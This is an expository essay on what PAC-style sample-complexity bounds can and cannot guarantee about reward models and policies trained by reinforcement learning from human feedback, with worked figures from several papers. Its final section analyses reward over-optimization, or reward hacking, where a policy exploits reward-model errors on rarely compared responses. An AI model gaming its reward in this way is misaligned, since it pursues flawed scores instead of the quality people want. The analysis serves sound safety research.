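# What PAC-style sample-complexity bounds can establish about learning from human feedback

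## What a PAC bound says and how systems learn from human feedback

A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound is a theorem that gives a number of examples sufficient for a learning algorithm to find, with high probability, a rule nearly as accurate as some stated target. Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984 for simple yes-or-no concepts, and theorists have since extended it to many other kinds of learning. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model trained only to continue text into an assistant that follows instructions. In RLHF, people compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce responses that the second one scores highly.

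Theorists have proved PAC-style bounds for several parts of this process, and people sometimes cite these bounds as evidence that the resulting systems are safe. Whether a bound supports that conclusion depends on details that short statements of the theorem often omit, especially where the data come from and what the error measures.

### The setting

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a small example that contains all the ingredients of a PAC learning problem. Suppose a man has a "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5'4" and 6'0". An algorithm receives the weights and heights of some randomly chosen men, each labeled "medium" or "not medium", and has to work out the rule. On a chart of weight against height, the rule is a rectangle. The algorithm is given this fact, but not the positions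 of the sides.

Each labelled record is an example. The algorithm chooses a rule, called a hypothesis, from a set called the hypothesis class, H, which here contains all upright rectangles. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction; the simplest assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. The men come from an unknown probability distribution D over weights and heights. A hypothesis's true error is its average loss over D, and its training error is its average loss on the records in hand. The algorithm can compute the training error but not the true error, because D is unknown.

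A PAC bound relies on two assumptions: every training example is drawn independently from D, and the true error is measured on future cases from the same D. The theory assumes nothing about the shape of D, which is its great attraction. But the second assumption is strong. As Skalse (2023) points out in *VC Theory Overview*, it excludes any distribution shift, so an input that is rare in training must also be rare in use.

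A class H is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given at least m(ε, δ) independent examples, returns a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same algorithm and the same function m must work for every distribution D and every target rule in H. The smallest such function is the sample complexity.

δ and ε bound different probabilities. δ bounds the probability of drawing a training set that leads to a hypothesis with error above ε. If a thousand teams each collected their own sample and trained on it, then with δ = 0.05 we would expect at most fifty of them to end up with such a hypothesis. The theorem provides no way for a team to tell whether it is one of the fifty. For a successful team, ε bounds the probability that its hypothesis, now fixed, errs on a future example from D. At ε = 0.01, the hypothesis errs on at most one future case in a hundred on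 average, and those errors may all fall in one small region of the input space.

Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) used a single parameter h to limit both error and the probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm had to miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. It also had to run in polynomial time. Blumer and colleagues used separate parameters for error (ε) and failure probability (δ), and analyzed how much data learning requires separately from how much computing time it requires. "PAC bound" now commonly refers to the data requirement alone.

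Valiant illustrates the two allowances with an urn that holds many marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. Someone who draws 2h(S + ln h) marbles will, with probability above 1 − 1/h, have seen the types that make up all but a fraction 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, this is about 2,900 draws. The guarantee holds even though a type that accounts for one marble in ten thousand will most likely be missing from the sample.

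### The bound for a finite class

The simplest PAC bound applies to a class with finitely many hypotheses, one of which makes no errors. The derivation in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) uses only elementary probability.

Let the algorithm return any hypothesis that fits all m training examples. Now take one bad hypothesis, meaning one with true error above ε. It gets a single random example right with probability at most 1 − ε. Because the draws are independent, it gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The algorithm can go wrong only if at least one bad hypothesis survives the whole sample. There are at most |H| of them, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So the chance of failure is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting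 this to be no larger than δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The bound depends on the size of the class because the algorithm picks its hypothesis after seeing the data. For a single hypothesis chosen beforehand, ln(1/δ)/ε examples would be enough. Letting the algorithm choose from the whole class adds ln|H| to the numerator.

For a class of 2^100 hypotheses, as many as 100-bit descriptions can distinguish, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Dividing their sum by ε gives about 7,200 examples, a small number for a choice among some 10^30 rules. Reducing δ from one in twenty to one in a million adds only about 1,100 examples, but reducing ε tenfold requires ten times as much data.

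The sample size in the bound then depends mainly on how large the class is. The textbook section *Probably Approximately Correct Learning* works out two cases with 30 yes-or-no attributes, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If the hypotheses are conjunctions ("attribute 3 is present and attribute 17 is absent"), 752 examples suffice. If they are all the yes-or-no functions of 30 attributes, the same formula gives about 14.9 billion examples. Only 1.07 billion different inputs exist, so an algorithm with that much data would hardly need to generalize.

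### When no hypothesis is perfect

The derivation assumed that a perfect hypothesis exists, so a single mistake was enough to eliminate a candidate. Human judgements seldom satisfy this assumption. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the raters who produced the preference data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time. When raters label the same responses differently, no function of the prompt and the responses can match every label.

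The "agnostic" version of PAC learning drops the requirement that some hypothesis in the class make no errors. Instead, the algorithm's hypothesis must have an error rate within ε of the best in the class. If the best hypothesis errs 30 per cent of the time, the guarantee at ε = 0.01 is an error rate of at most 31 per cent.

It also increases the number of examples needed, because the algorithm can no longer discard a hypothesis at its first mistake. It has to estimate error rates and compare them, and the uncertainty of an average over m independent examples shrinks only as 1/√m. By Hoeffding's inequality, for one fixed hypothesis with losses between 0 and 1, the training error differs from the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David apply the union bound over the class to get a sufficient sample size of 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², so halving ε quadruples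 the requirement instead of doubling it. For the same 2^100 hypotheses, ε and δ as before, the requirement rises from about 7,200 examples to about 1.46 million.

### Infinite classes and the need for a restriction

The first example has infinitely many rectangles, so ln|H| is useless for them. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces it. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, it contains a hypothesis that produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Intervals on a line can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points they can't include the outer two and leave out the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. For upright rectangles in the plane, it is 4. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but one family of sine-based classifiers has a single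 parameter and infinite VC dimension.

Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable in this sense, for yes-or-no labels, exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. They also gave an explicit sufficient sample size, the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). For rectangles with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 33,000 examples. An argument specific to rectangles, in the same paper, needs only about 1,750. General-purpose bounds are loose even on toy problems, and for large neural networks they can be too loose to guarantee anything.

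The no-free-lunch theorem shows that an algorithm cannot avoid this issue by allowing every function. In the textbook's version, take any learning algorithm and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution, with a perfect labelling rule, on which the algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. To see why, pick 2m inputs and label each by a coin flip. A sample of m examples reveals the labels of at most half of them. On the others, any prediction is right half the time, so the expected error is at least a quarter, and some labelling must give an expected error at least that high.

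Sutherland (2025), in the lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, stresses that the hard distribution in the no-free-lunch theorem depends on the algorithm and the sample size m, and that the world is not a sequence of coin flips, so some classes do work better than others in practice. The theorem still implies that a distribution-free guarantee always requires a restricted class. In the agnostic case, the restriction is harmless only if the class contains a good hypothesis, which the bound does not establish. Nearly all the prompts and responses that arise when a language model is used are absent from its training data, so its accuracy on them depends on how well the restriction suits the task.

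### Four results that resemble one another

Writing about learning from feedback often runs together four kinds of result.

Convergence in the limit is the weakest guarantee in practical terms. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the error in a reward function's fitted parameters, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution as the number of comparisons n grows. Statisticians use this result to construct confidence intervals. But a limit theorem by itself doesn't bound the error at any particular n, so it can't establish whether 30,000 comparisons are enough for the normal approximation to be accurate.

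A sample-complexity bound gives a number of samples before any training takes place. The figures of 7,200 and 1.46 million are examples. Because the bound has to hold for every distribution, it covers the worst one, and an ordinary problem may need far less data.

A generalization bound is calculated after training by adding a margin to the finished model's training error. The margin depends on the size of the class and of the sample. Suppose a hypothesis from the class of 2^100 hypotheses gets 3 per cent of 50,000 training examples wrong. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a margin of 2.7 points, so with 95 per cent confidence the true error is at most 5.7 per cent. The mathematics is the same as before, and Sutherland treats "how many samples for this error" and "how much error for these samples" as equivalent questions, but the answer now also uses the training error the model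 achieved.

Testing a model on held-out data does not require a hypothesis class. If nobody has used the test examples to choose the model, it can be treated as one fixed hypothesis, and Hoeffding's inequality applies without the union bound. About 18,400 fresh examples are enough to estimate its true error to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however many parameters it has. The test does not show why the model generalizes or predict how well the next one will, but it usually gives by far the most precise estimate of the tested model's error.

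All of these except the first give a specific error at a specific sample size, and all of them refer to the distribution the examples came from.

### How RLHF works

Developers start with a language model trained to predict text and usually fine-tune it first on good answers written by people. The result is the reference model. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a policy, π_ref, that assigns a probability to every response y for each prompt x. Three stages follow.

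In the first stage, raters compare responses. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and its answer was preferred. Choosing between two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, so comparisons are cheaper to collect at scale. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 training prompts at this stage. A rater ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

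In the second stage, a reward model learns from the comparisons a function r(x, y) that gives each response y to a prompt x a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. A rater therefore prefers y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))), which is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal and 73 per cent when y has an advantage of one unit. Training selects the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine an absolute level of quality. Theorists mostly analyse a version in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression. In practice, developers take a language model, replace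 its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network.

In the third stage the policy itself changes. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples prompts, lets the policy respond, and shifts probability towards responses with high scores. It seeks the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Without it the policy may drift to responses that score well through a flaw in the estimate.

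The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With τ = 0.5, a one-unit advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds against another by about 7.4. A smaller τ makes the policy follow the reward model more closely, including where the reward model is wrong. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the reward through the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, so it can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

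### Where a PAC bound could apply

A PAC bound needs independent draws from a fixed distribution, a class of hypotheses and a loss. Fitting the reward model comes closest to meeting these requirements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explicitly describes the dataset of comparisons as a sample from a distribution of human preferences. The loss can be the rate of wrongly predicted choices or the error in the estimated reward. Theorists have worked out this case in the most detail, usually under the Bradley-Terry model.

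Real data only roughly fit the assumption of independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ouyang and colleagues found the pairs from a single ranking "very correlated". When they shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together as one unit. Their 33,000 prompts could produce anything from 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, but a formula that assumes independence should use a number much nearer to 33,000. The right number may be lower still, because one customer could contribute up to 200 prompts. Developers can also collect new comparisons on responses from the latest policy. The later data then depend on the earlier data, and the full dataset no longer comes from a single fixed distribution.

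Policy optimization uses another sample, which consists of prompts without human labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000 at this stage. A bound could show that a policy with a high average score on those prompts will also have a high average score on new prompts from the same source. However, the score comes from the reward model, and the bound does not establish whether raters would agree with it. A guarantee about true reward has to combine the reward-modeling and policy-optimization stages, and account for the optimized policy producing different responses from those the raters compared. DPO has no separate reward-modeling stage but faces the same difficulty, since a policy can predict the recorded comparisons well and still put probability on responses that were not in any comparison.

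Researchers can also test the finished policy on held-out prompts. For InstructGPT, these prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training, and raters preferred the largest model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85 ± 3 per cent of the time. A confidence interval like this applies to prompts from the same source and judgements by similar raters.

In deployment, the prompts come from users, and the responses come from a policy that has changed since the raters judged the outputs of earlier versions. No sample from this distribution exists beforehand, so a bound proved for the training distribution applies to it only under a further assumption about how much the two differ. Some theorems assume no distribution, including those for online learning, which the essay *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* discusses alongside the PAC setting. In online learning,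 the algorithm is given the right answer after each prediction, and for some hypothesis classes it makes few more mistakes in total than the best hypothesis, even if an adversary picks the sequence. Such a bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur, so the algorithm may still be wrong on the most important decision.

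## Estimating a reward function from comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves the basic theorem about fitting a reward model. The theorem bounds the distance between the true reward and the reward estimated from raters' choices, assuming that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

### The model and the estimate

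The theorem assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). Here φ is a known, fixed function that turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of d numbers, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. (Zhu and colleagues write φ(s, a), with s for the prompt and a for the response.) In a language model, φ(x, y) would be the numbers that enter the last layer, although φ changes when developers train the whole network.

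For comparison number i, let z_i be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rater makes the recorded choice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ·z_i)). If raters choose independently, the probability of the whole record is the product

likelihood(θ) = ∏ 1/(1 + e^(−θ·z_i)).

The maximum-likelihood estimate, θ̂, is the list of weights that makes this product largest. Equivalently, it minimizes the sum of ln(1 + e^(−θ·z_i)), so computing it is a logistic regression on feature differences.

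Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses and 73 prefer the first. The estimated reward gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If all 100 prefer the first, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite estimate is best. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that θ has length at most B and every feature vector has length at most L, which keeps all rewards between −LB and LB.

### The error bound

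Their Lemma 3.1 gives, for any λ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

Here θ* is the list of true weights, n is the number of comparisons, and C is a constant, the same for every problem. The number γ depends on how one-sided the raters' choices can be. The matrix Σ is the average of z_i z_iᵀ over the data, so it shows how much and in which combinations the features of the compared responses differed. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number the analyst chooses to keep the calculation well defined when some features never differ.

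The subscript on the left specifies how to measure the error. If v is the vector of errors in the weights, then v·z_i is the resulting error in the reward difference for pair i, and ‖v‖_Σ² is the average of (v·z_i)² over the comparisons. With λ = 0, the lemma therefore bounds the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences on the pairs that raters compared.

The lemma treats the sampled pairs as fixed, so δ accounts only for randomness in the raters' choices. A PAC bound for new pairs also requires showing that the sampled pairs represent the training distribution well.

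The estimate θ̂ minimizes a loss averaged over the comparisons. Around its minimum, this loss has curvature of at least γ‖v‖_Σ² in direction v. At the true weights θ*, the slope of the loss is an average of n random terms with mean zero, each of which depends on the difference between a rater's actual choice and its probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the size of this slope is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n). Since θ̂ fits the data at least as well as θ* does, the distance between them can't be much more than the slope divided by the curvature, which is the first term of the bound.

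### Directions that no comparison tested

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which the data-weighted error shrinks to zero as n grows, even though the data contain nothing about the best response. Four responses have the features (1,1,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,0) and (0,0,1). Half of the comparisons set the first response against the second, and the other half set the second against the third. The first kind of comparison reveals the first weight and the second kind reveals the second, but the third weight never enters the likelihood. If the true weights are (0.1, −0.1, 1), the fourth response is by far the best, but no comparison includes it.

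Taking λ > 0 doesn't fix this. In an untested direction, an error e has norm √λ·|e|, so the lemma's bound on |e| never falls below CB, however many comparisons there are. The assumption that θ has length at most B already limits the error to 2B.

Some features, such as one that marks a rare kind of harmful response, fall between these extremes because they vary rarely. If a feature differs by one unit in one comparison in a thousand, independently of the other features, the bound on the error in its weight is about 32 times (√1000) larger than for a feature that differs by one unit every time. Reaching the same bound takes a thousand times as many comparisons.

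The restriction to tested pairs also applies without linear features. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimizes an average mismatch between true and predicted choice probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so pairs that never appear have no weight. If the model is right, the best fit with unlimited data reproduces the true probabilities on essentially every pair that does appear.

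Even on tested pairs, raters' choices show only the difference in reward between two responses. Both responses normally answer the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt are known only up to a constant, which can differ between prompts. A reward model could therefore correctly rank two answers to a dangerous request without providing any evidence that the better one is acceptable.

Zhu and colleagues fix the additive constant in the reward by requiring the weights in θ to sum to zero. When each response has its own weight, this is enough to identify the rewards as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other, the difference in reward between the pairs remains unknown.

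### The cost of near-certain preferences

The lemma defines γ as 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)). This equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers a response with a reward advantage of LB. γ is 1/4 when the choice is even and close to zero when it is nearly certain. The number of comparisons required for a given error is proportional to 1/γ².

| LB | Preference at a gap of LB | 1/γ² as the lemma states it | 1/γ² as its proof derives it |
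|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 26 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,600 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4.9 × 10^8 | 2.4 × 10^17 |

The last two columns differ because two rewards between −LB and LB can be 2LB apart. The lemma's proof uses 2LB, so the LB in its statement appears to be a slip, and the proof supports the larger figures. With either value, the bound soon becomes useless as LB grows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, note that near-certain preferences are common in practice, for instance when a question has a single correct answer.

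Part of this growth comes from the proof, which allows for as much noise in a near-certain choice as in an even one, although near-certain choices hardly vary. When all pairs have the same gap, the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression has 1/γ in place of 1/γ², which is about 150 instead of 22,600 at a gap of 5. The bound also treats every comparison as if it had the largest gap the assumptions allow, even if most gaps are small.

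But some of the growth is real. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 7, and raters compare each with a poor response whose reward is 0. In a thousand comparisons each, the response with reward 5 loses about seven times and the other about once, so telling them apart takes a great many labels. If raters compare the two good responses directly, the better one wins 88 per cent of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough.

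Mingyu Chen and colleagues build an algorithm, SE-POPO, on this observation. It collects labels during training and periodically updates the policy that generates the opposing responses, so that raters compare strong responses with other strong ones. The number of labels it needs grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, which some earlier theorists had suspected was impossible. The algorithm helps developers who can choose what raters compare next, but not those limited to an existing dataset.

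Another way to keep the factor small is to assume a narrow range of rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the probability that a rater prefers one response to another can't exceed 73 per cent. Two raters who choose independently with these probabilities would agree at most 61 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, so the assumption doesn't fit that dataset.

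Large gaps between rewards are a problem only for estimating the size of the difference, and they make it easier to get the order right. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) measures accuracy as the share of pairs that the estimate orders correctly, and an estimation error reverses a pair only if it is larger than the gap between the two rewards. Pukdee and colleagues also find that learning needs less data when gaps are large and the comparisons connect the responses well. A few labels can therefore establish that one response is far better than another, even when the bound on the size of the difference is vacuous. Sizes still matter in RLHF because the policy's probabilities depend on e^(r(x, y)/τ), not only on the ranking.

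### Rankings of several responses

Raters often rank more than two responses, as they did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues model these rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to K responses. The rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. The reward can be fitted by maximizing the probability of the complete rankings, or by splitting each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treating them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did.

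For the split version, Zhu and colleagues prove the same bound as for pairs, with 2LB in γ. The n in this bound is the number of rankings, so a ranking of nine responses counts once even though it contains 36 pairs. The extra pairs help only by testing more directions.

The bound for complete rankings has an additional factor of K⁴ inside the square root and a smaller γ, e^(−4LB). With K = 9 and LB = 1, and ignoring the unknown constants, it requires roughly 200,000 times as many rankings as the split version.

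This comparison of bounds favors the wrong method. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, as n grows, the estimate from complete rankings has the smaller variance. It also had the smaller error in their simulations, which used three random features, K = 4 and K = 9, and between 10 and 500 rankings. Its advantage was greater at K = 9. They attribute the K⁴ to a loose analysis. A method with a worse upper bound may still be the better one, because the bound only limits how large its error can be.

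### From a rate to a number of labels

Zhu and colleagues don't give a value for C, so their lemma establishes how the required number of comparisons scales, but not how many are enough. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the requirement, and halving the tolerated error quadruples it. With 1,000 features, a tolerated error of 0.1, δ = 0.05, gaps of at most 1 and λ = 0, the formula gives 2.6 million times C². That is about 10 million comparisons if C is 2 and 260 million if C is 10.

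The 2026 paper by Guoxi Chen and colleagues supplies the missing constants. For linear rewards, if the comparisons test every direction, their bound with λ = 0 is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (1/γ) · √( (d + 2√(d ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ))/n ),

where γ is again p(1 − p) at the largest possible gap. Now the example has an answer. About 2.9 million comparisons suffice if no gap exceeds 1, about 2.6 billion if gaps reach 5, and about 55 trillion if they reach 10. InstructGPT's reward model had some 33,000 training prompts. The explicit constants make the bound usable in principle, but they leave the exponential growth in place. And even the smallest of these figures counts labels as if all were equally informative. By the analysis in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a label from a rater paying half attention carries only about a quarter of the information when rewards are close.

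Guoxi Chen and colleagues also call their bound tighter because it has no λB² term. In the older bound, this term does not shrink as the sample size n grows if λ is fixed. The gain is small for linear rewards, because Zhu and colleagues already allow λ = 0 when the data cover every direction and otherwise suggest shrinking λ as n grows.

The larger change is for rewards that are not linear in their parameters. For these rewards, the older bound includes an error that no amount of data removes. The error comes from an average of rating noise multiplied by the curvature of the reward function. Zhu and colleagues bound this average by its largest possible value. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the noise has mean zero, so most of the average cancels as comparisons accumulate, and the total error bound goes to zero. In a second theorem, they evaluate the coverage of the data at the learned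 parameters instead of the unknown true ones, so a developer can calculate it.

The bounds require that the true reward belong to the class of functions the developer fits, and that the comparisons test every direction. The nonlinear result also requires the sample size to exceed some unspecified threshold and B to lie below a limit that falls as the number of parameters rises.

Their experiment tests the advice on data collection that follows from the theory, not the bound itself. The task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. The simulator's reward function supplied the preferences, so no human raters took part. A reward model with 84 parameters, trained on 100 comparisons, ordered 73.4 per cent of pairs correctly. Adding 50 random comparisons raised this to 77.4 per cent, while adding 50 that the algorithm chose to cover the least-tested direction raised it to 96.4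 per cent.

That is strong evidence, though from one small task, that the choice of comparisons can matter more than their number. The bound does not guarantee such accuracy. With 84 parameters and 150 comparisons, even the linear formula, assuming every choice is close to 50–50, permits an error of 3.7 in reward differences. An error that large would turn a 50–50 choice into a 98 per cent preference.

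### Several imperfect sources of preferences

All these results assume that every label follows one true reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. In each of T rounds, an algorithm chooses a policy, and M sources (raters, experts or other models) compare the policy's output with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's choice probabilities may deviate from those of an ideal rater, but each source's deviations must total at most ω over all rounds. Regret here is the total shortfall in the chosen policies' chances of beating the reference, as judged by the ideal rater.

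Their algorithm achieves a regret of about √(T/M) + ω, leaving out logarithms and factors for the number of features. Adding sources reduces only the first term, by averaging out random noise. With T = 10,000 rounds and M = 25 sources, that term is 20. If each source is off by an average of one percentage point per round, ω is 100, so adding sources brings little benefit. If the algorithm must also learn how its environment responds to its actions, the regret includes another term that extra sources don't reduce.

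No algorithm can avoid the dependence on ω. Suppose the ideal rater prefers one of two possible responses to the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/T and the other with probability 1/2. If all sources flip coins instead, their deviations stay within the allowance, and the labels carry no information about which response is better. Any algorithm will then pick the worse one about half the time on average, for a total regret of about ω/2.

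Treating imperfect labels as unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm that pools all labels has a regret of about ω√T, up to a maximum of T. In the numerical example, that is 10,000, equal to the number of rounds. The bias shifts the pooled estimate, and because the algorithm's margin of error allows only for random noise, it can exclude the true value. Their own algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to the comparisons about which its current estimate is most uncertain.

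The average loss per round approaches zero only if ω grows more slowly than T, so the sources must on average become nearly perfect. Raters with a constant bias of one percentage point don't meet this condition, because their ω is 0.01T. The algorithm also needs an upper bound on ω in advance, and its guarantee can fail if the true value is higher. The labels alone can't supply that bound, since perfect raters would also produce coin-flip labels if both responses were exactly as good as the reference.

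## From an accurate reward model to a good policy

The bounds on reward estimation limit a reward model's average error on pairs like those that raters compared, but a policy trained against the model soon produces different kinds of responses. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the model overestimates them. Large overestimates are most likely to remain on the kinds of responses that raters rarely compared, and they barely change the average error because those responses are rare in the training data.

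Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores every response correctly except one, which has a reward of 0 but gets a score of 1. If the training distribution produces that response once in 10,000 draws, the model's average error is 0.0001. But if the best other response has a reward of 0.9, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response gets 0 instead of 0.9, a regret of 0.9. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

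Developers see a gradual version of this problem, known as reward over-optimization or reward hacking. During training, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the true quality of the responses improves at first and then declines. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting. Testing on held-out comparisons would reveal that a reward model had merely memorized its data, but it can't show how a reward model scores responses that appear in no comparison.

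Huang and colleagues also argue that over-optimization happens because current algorithms use the information in the comparisons badly, not because the comparisons contain too little information for any algorithm to avoid it. Several algorithms provably avoid the worst cases, but none can find a good response if the data contain no information about it.

### When a training distribution is safe

In a summary of the paper, its first author, Lukas Fluri, defines when a training distribution is safe and presents a series of theorems about safety. The definition uses a tolerated average error ε and a tolerated regret L, with regret scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A training distribution D is safe if, for every reward model whose average error over D is at most ε as a fraction of the true reward's range, any policy that is optimal for that model has a true regret below L.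 D is therefore unsafe if even one reward model within the error limit has an optimal policy with a true regret of L or more, however unlikely training is to find that model.

Theorem 3.1 shows that if D gives every possible pair of prompt and response a positive probability, then for any L above zero, some ε above zero makes D safe. This is because an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/p on a pair with probability p. As ε shrinks, the error on every pair shrinks too, until the policy that looks best is nearly the best.

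Proposition 3.2 gives a value of ε that is small enough. When the policy gives one response to each prompt, as in RLHF, D is safe if

ε < p_min · L · ρ / √2.

Here p_min is the probability of the rarest pair, and ρ is the gap in average reward between the best and worst policies, divided by the range of the reward function. Since ρ is at most 1, if the rarest pair has probability 10⁻⁶ and the tolerated regret is 0.1, ε must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ even in the best case. Fluri and colleagues prove that the formula is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not loosen this requirement much. If error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, reducing it from 0.1 to 7 × 10⁻⁸ takes about two trillion times as many.

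Text responses can be far less likely than one in a million. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about 10^−470. The guarantee in Theorem 3.1 holds for language models but has no practical use for them.

If a developer instead fixes ε and looks for better data, Corollary 3.4 describes cases in which no data are good enough. Suppose there are at least 1/ε policies that each have a regret of L or more, and no two of them ever give the same response to the same prompt. The probabilities that D assigns to the different policies' responses then add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's responses have a total probability of at most ε. A reward model can be wrong about all of that policy's responses, by the full range of the reward, and still meet the error limit. With ε = 0.01, a hundred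 such policies are enough to make every distribution unsafe.

Lukas Fluri argues that this condition is realistic because a chatbot can give a harmful answer in many languages and styles, for instance with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be nearly absent from any dataset. But the theorem requires more than this example shows. Regret is an average over prompts, so each of the hundred policies has to be bad on average, not only on dangerous requests. If dangerous requests make up 1 per cent of prompts, a policy that answers all of them in the worst way and everything else perfectly has a regret of about 0.01, which is acceptable under the definition when L = 0.1.

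For training without a penalty, Theorem 3.5 of the paper also gives a list of linear inequalities that D satisfies if and only if it is safe. Their coefficients depend on the true reward function and on which policies have high regret, so only someone who already knew the true reward could check them.

Fluri acknowledges the main limitation of the analysis, which is that it covers the worst reward model that meets the error limit and ignores how likely training is to produce it. Deep learning often does better than its worst case, and Fluri counts the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. A reward model that is right about a harmful answer in every style except one is an unusual function, and a restricted hypothesis class may not contain it. With linear rewards, for example, an estimate can be accurate for a response that nobody compared if the response's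 features are combinations of features that the comparisons tested.

### How much the KL penalty helps

Fluri and colleagues also prove that training with the KL penalty produces a policy with less regret than the reference policy if the reward model's error is small enough. The result requires that D covers every state-action pair and that the reference policy is not already optimal.

Their Theorem 6.1 is the corresponding negative result. If every prompt has at least one response with a low true reward and a sufficiently low probability under the reference policy, then the data that the reference policy generates are unsafe for RLHF, even with the penalty. How low the probability must be depends on ε, L and the strength of the penalty. The condition probably holds for language models, because they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of all possible responses.

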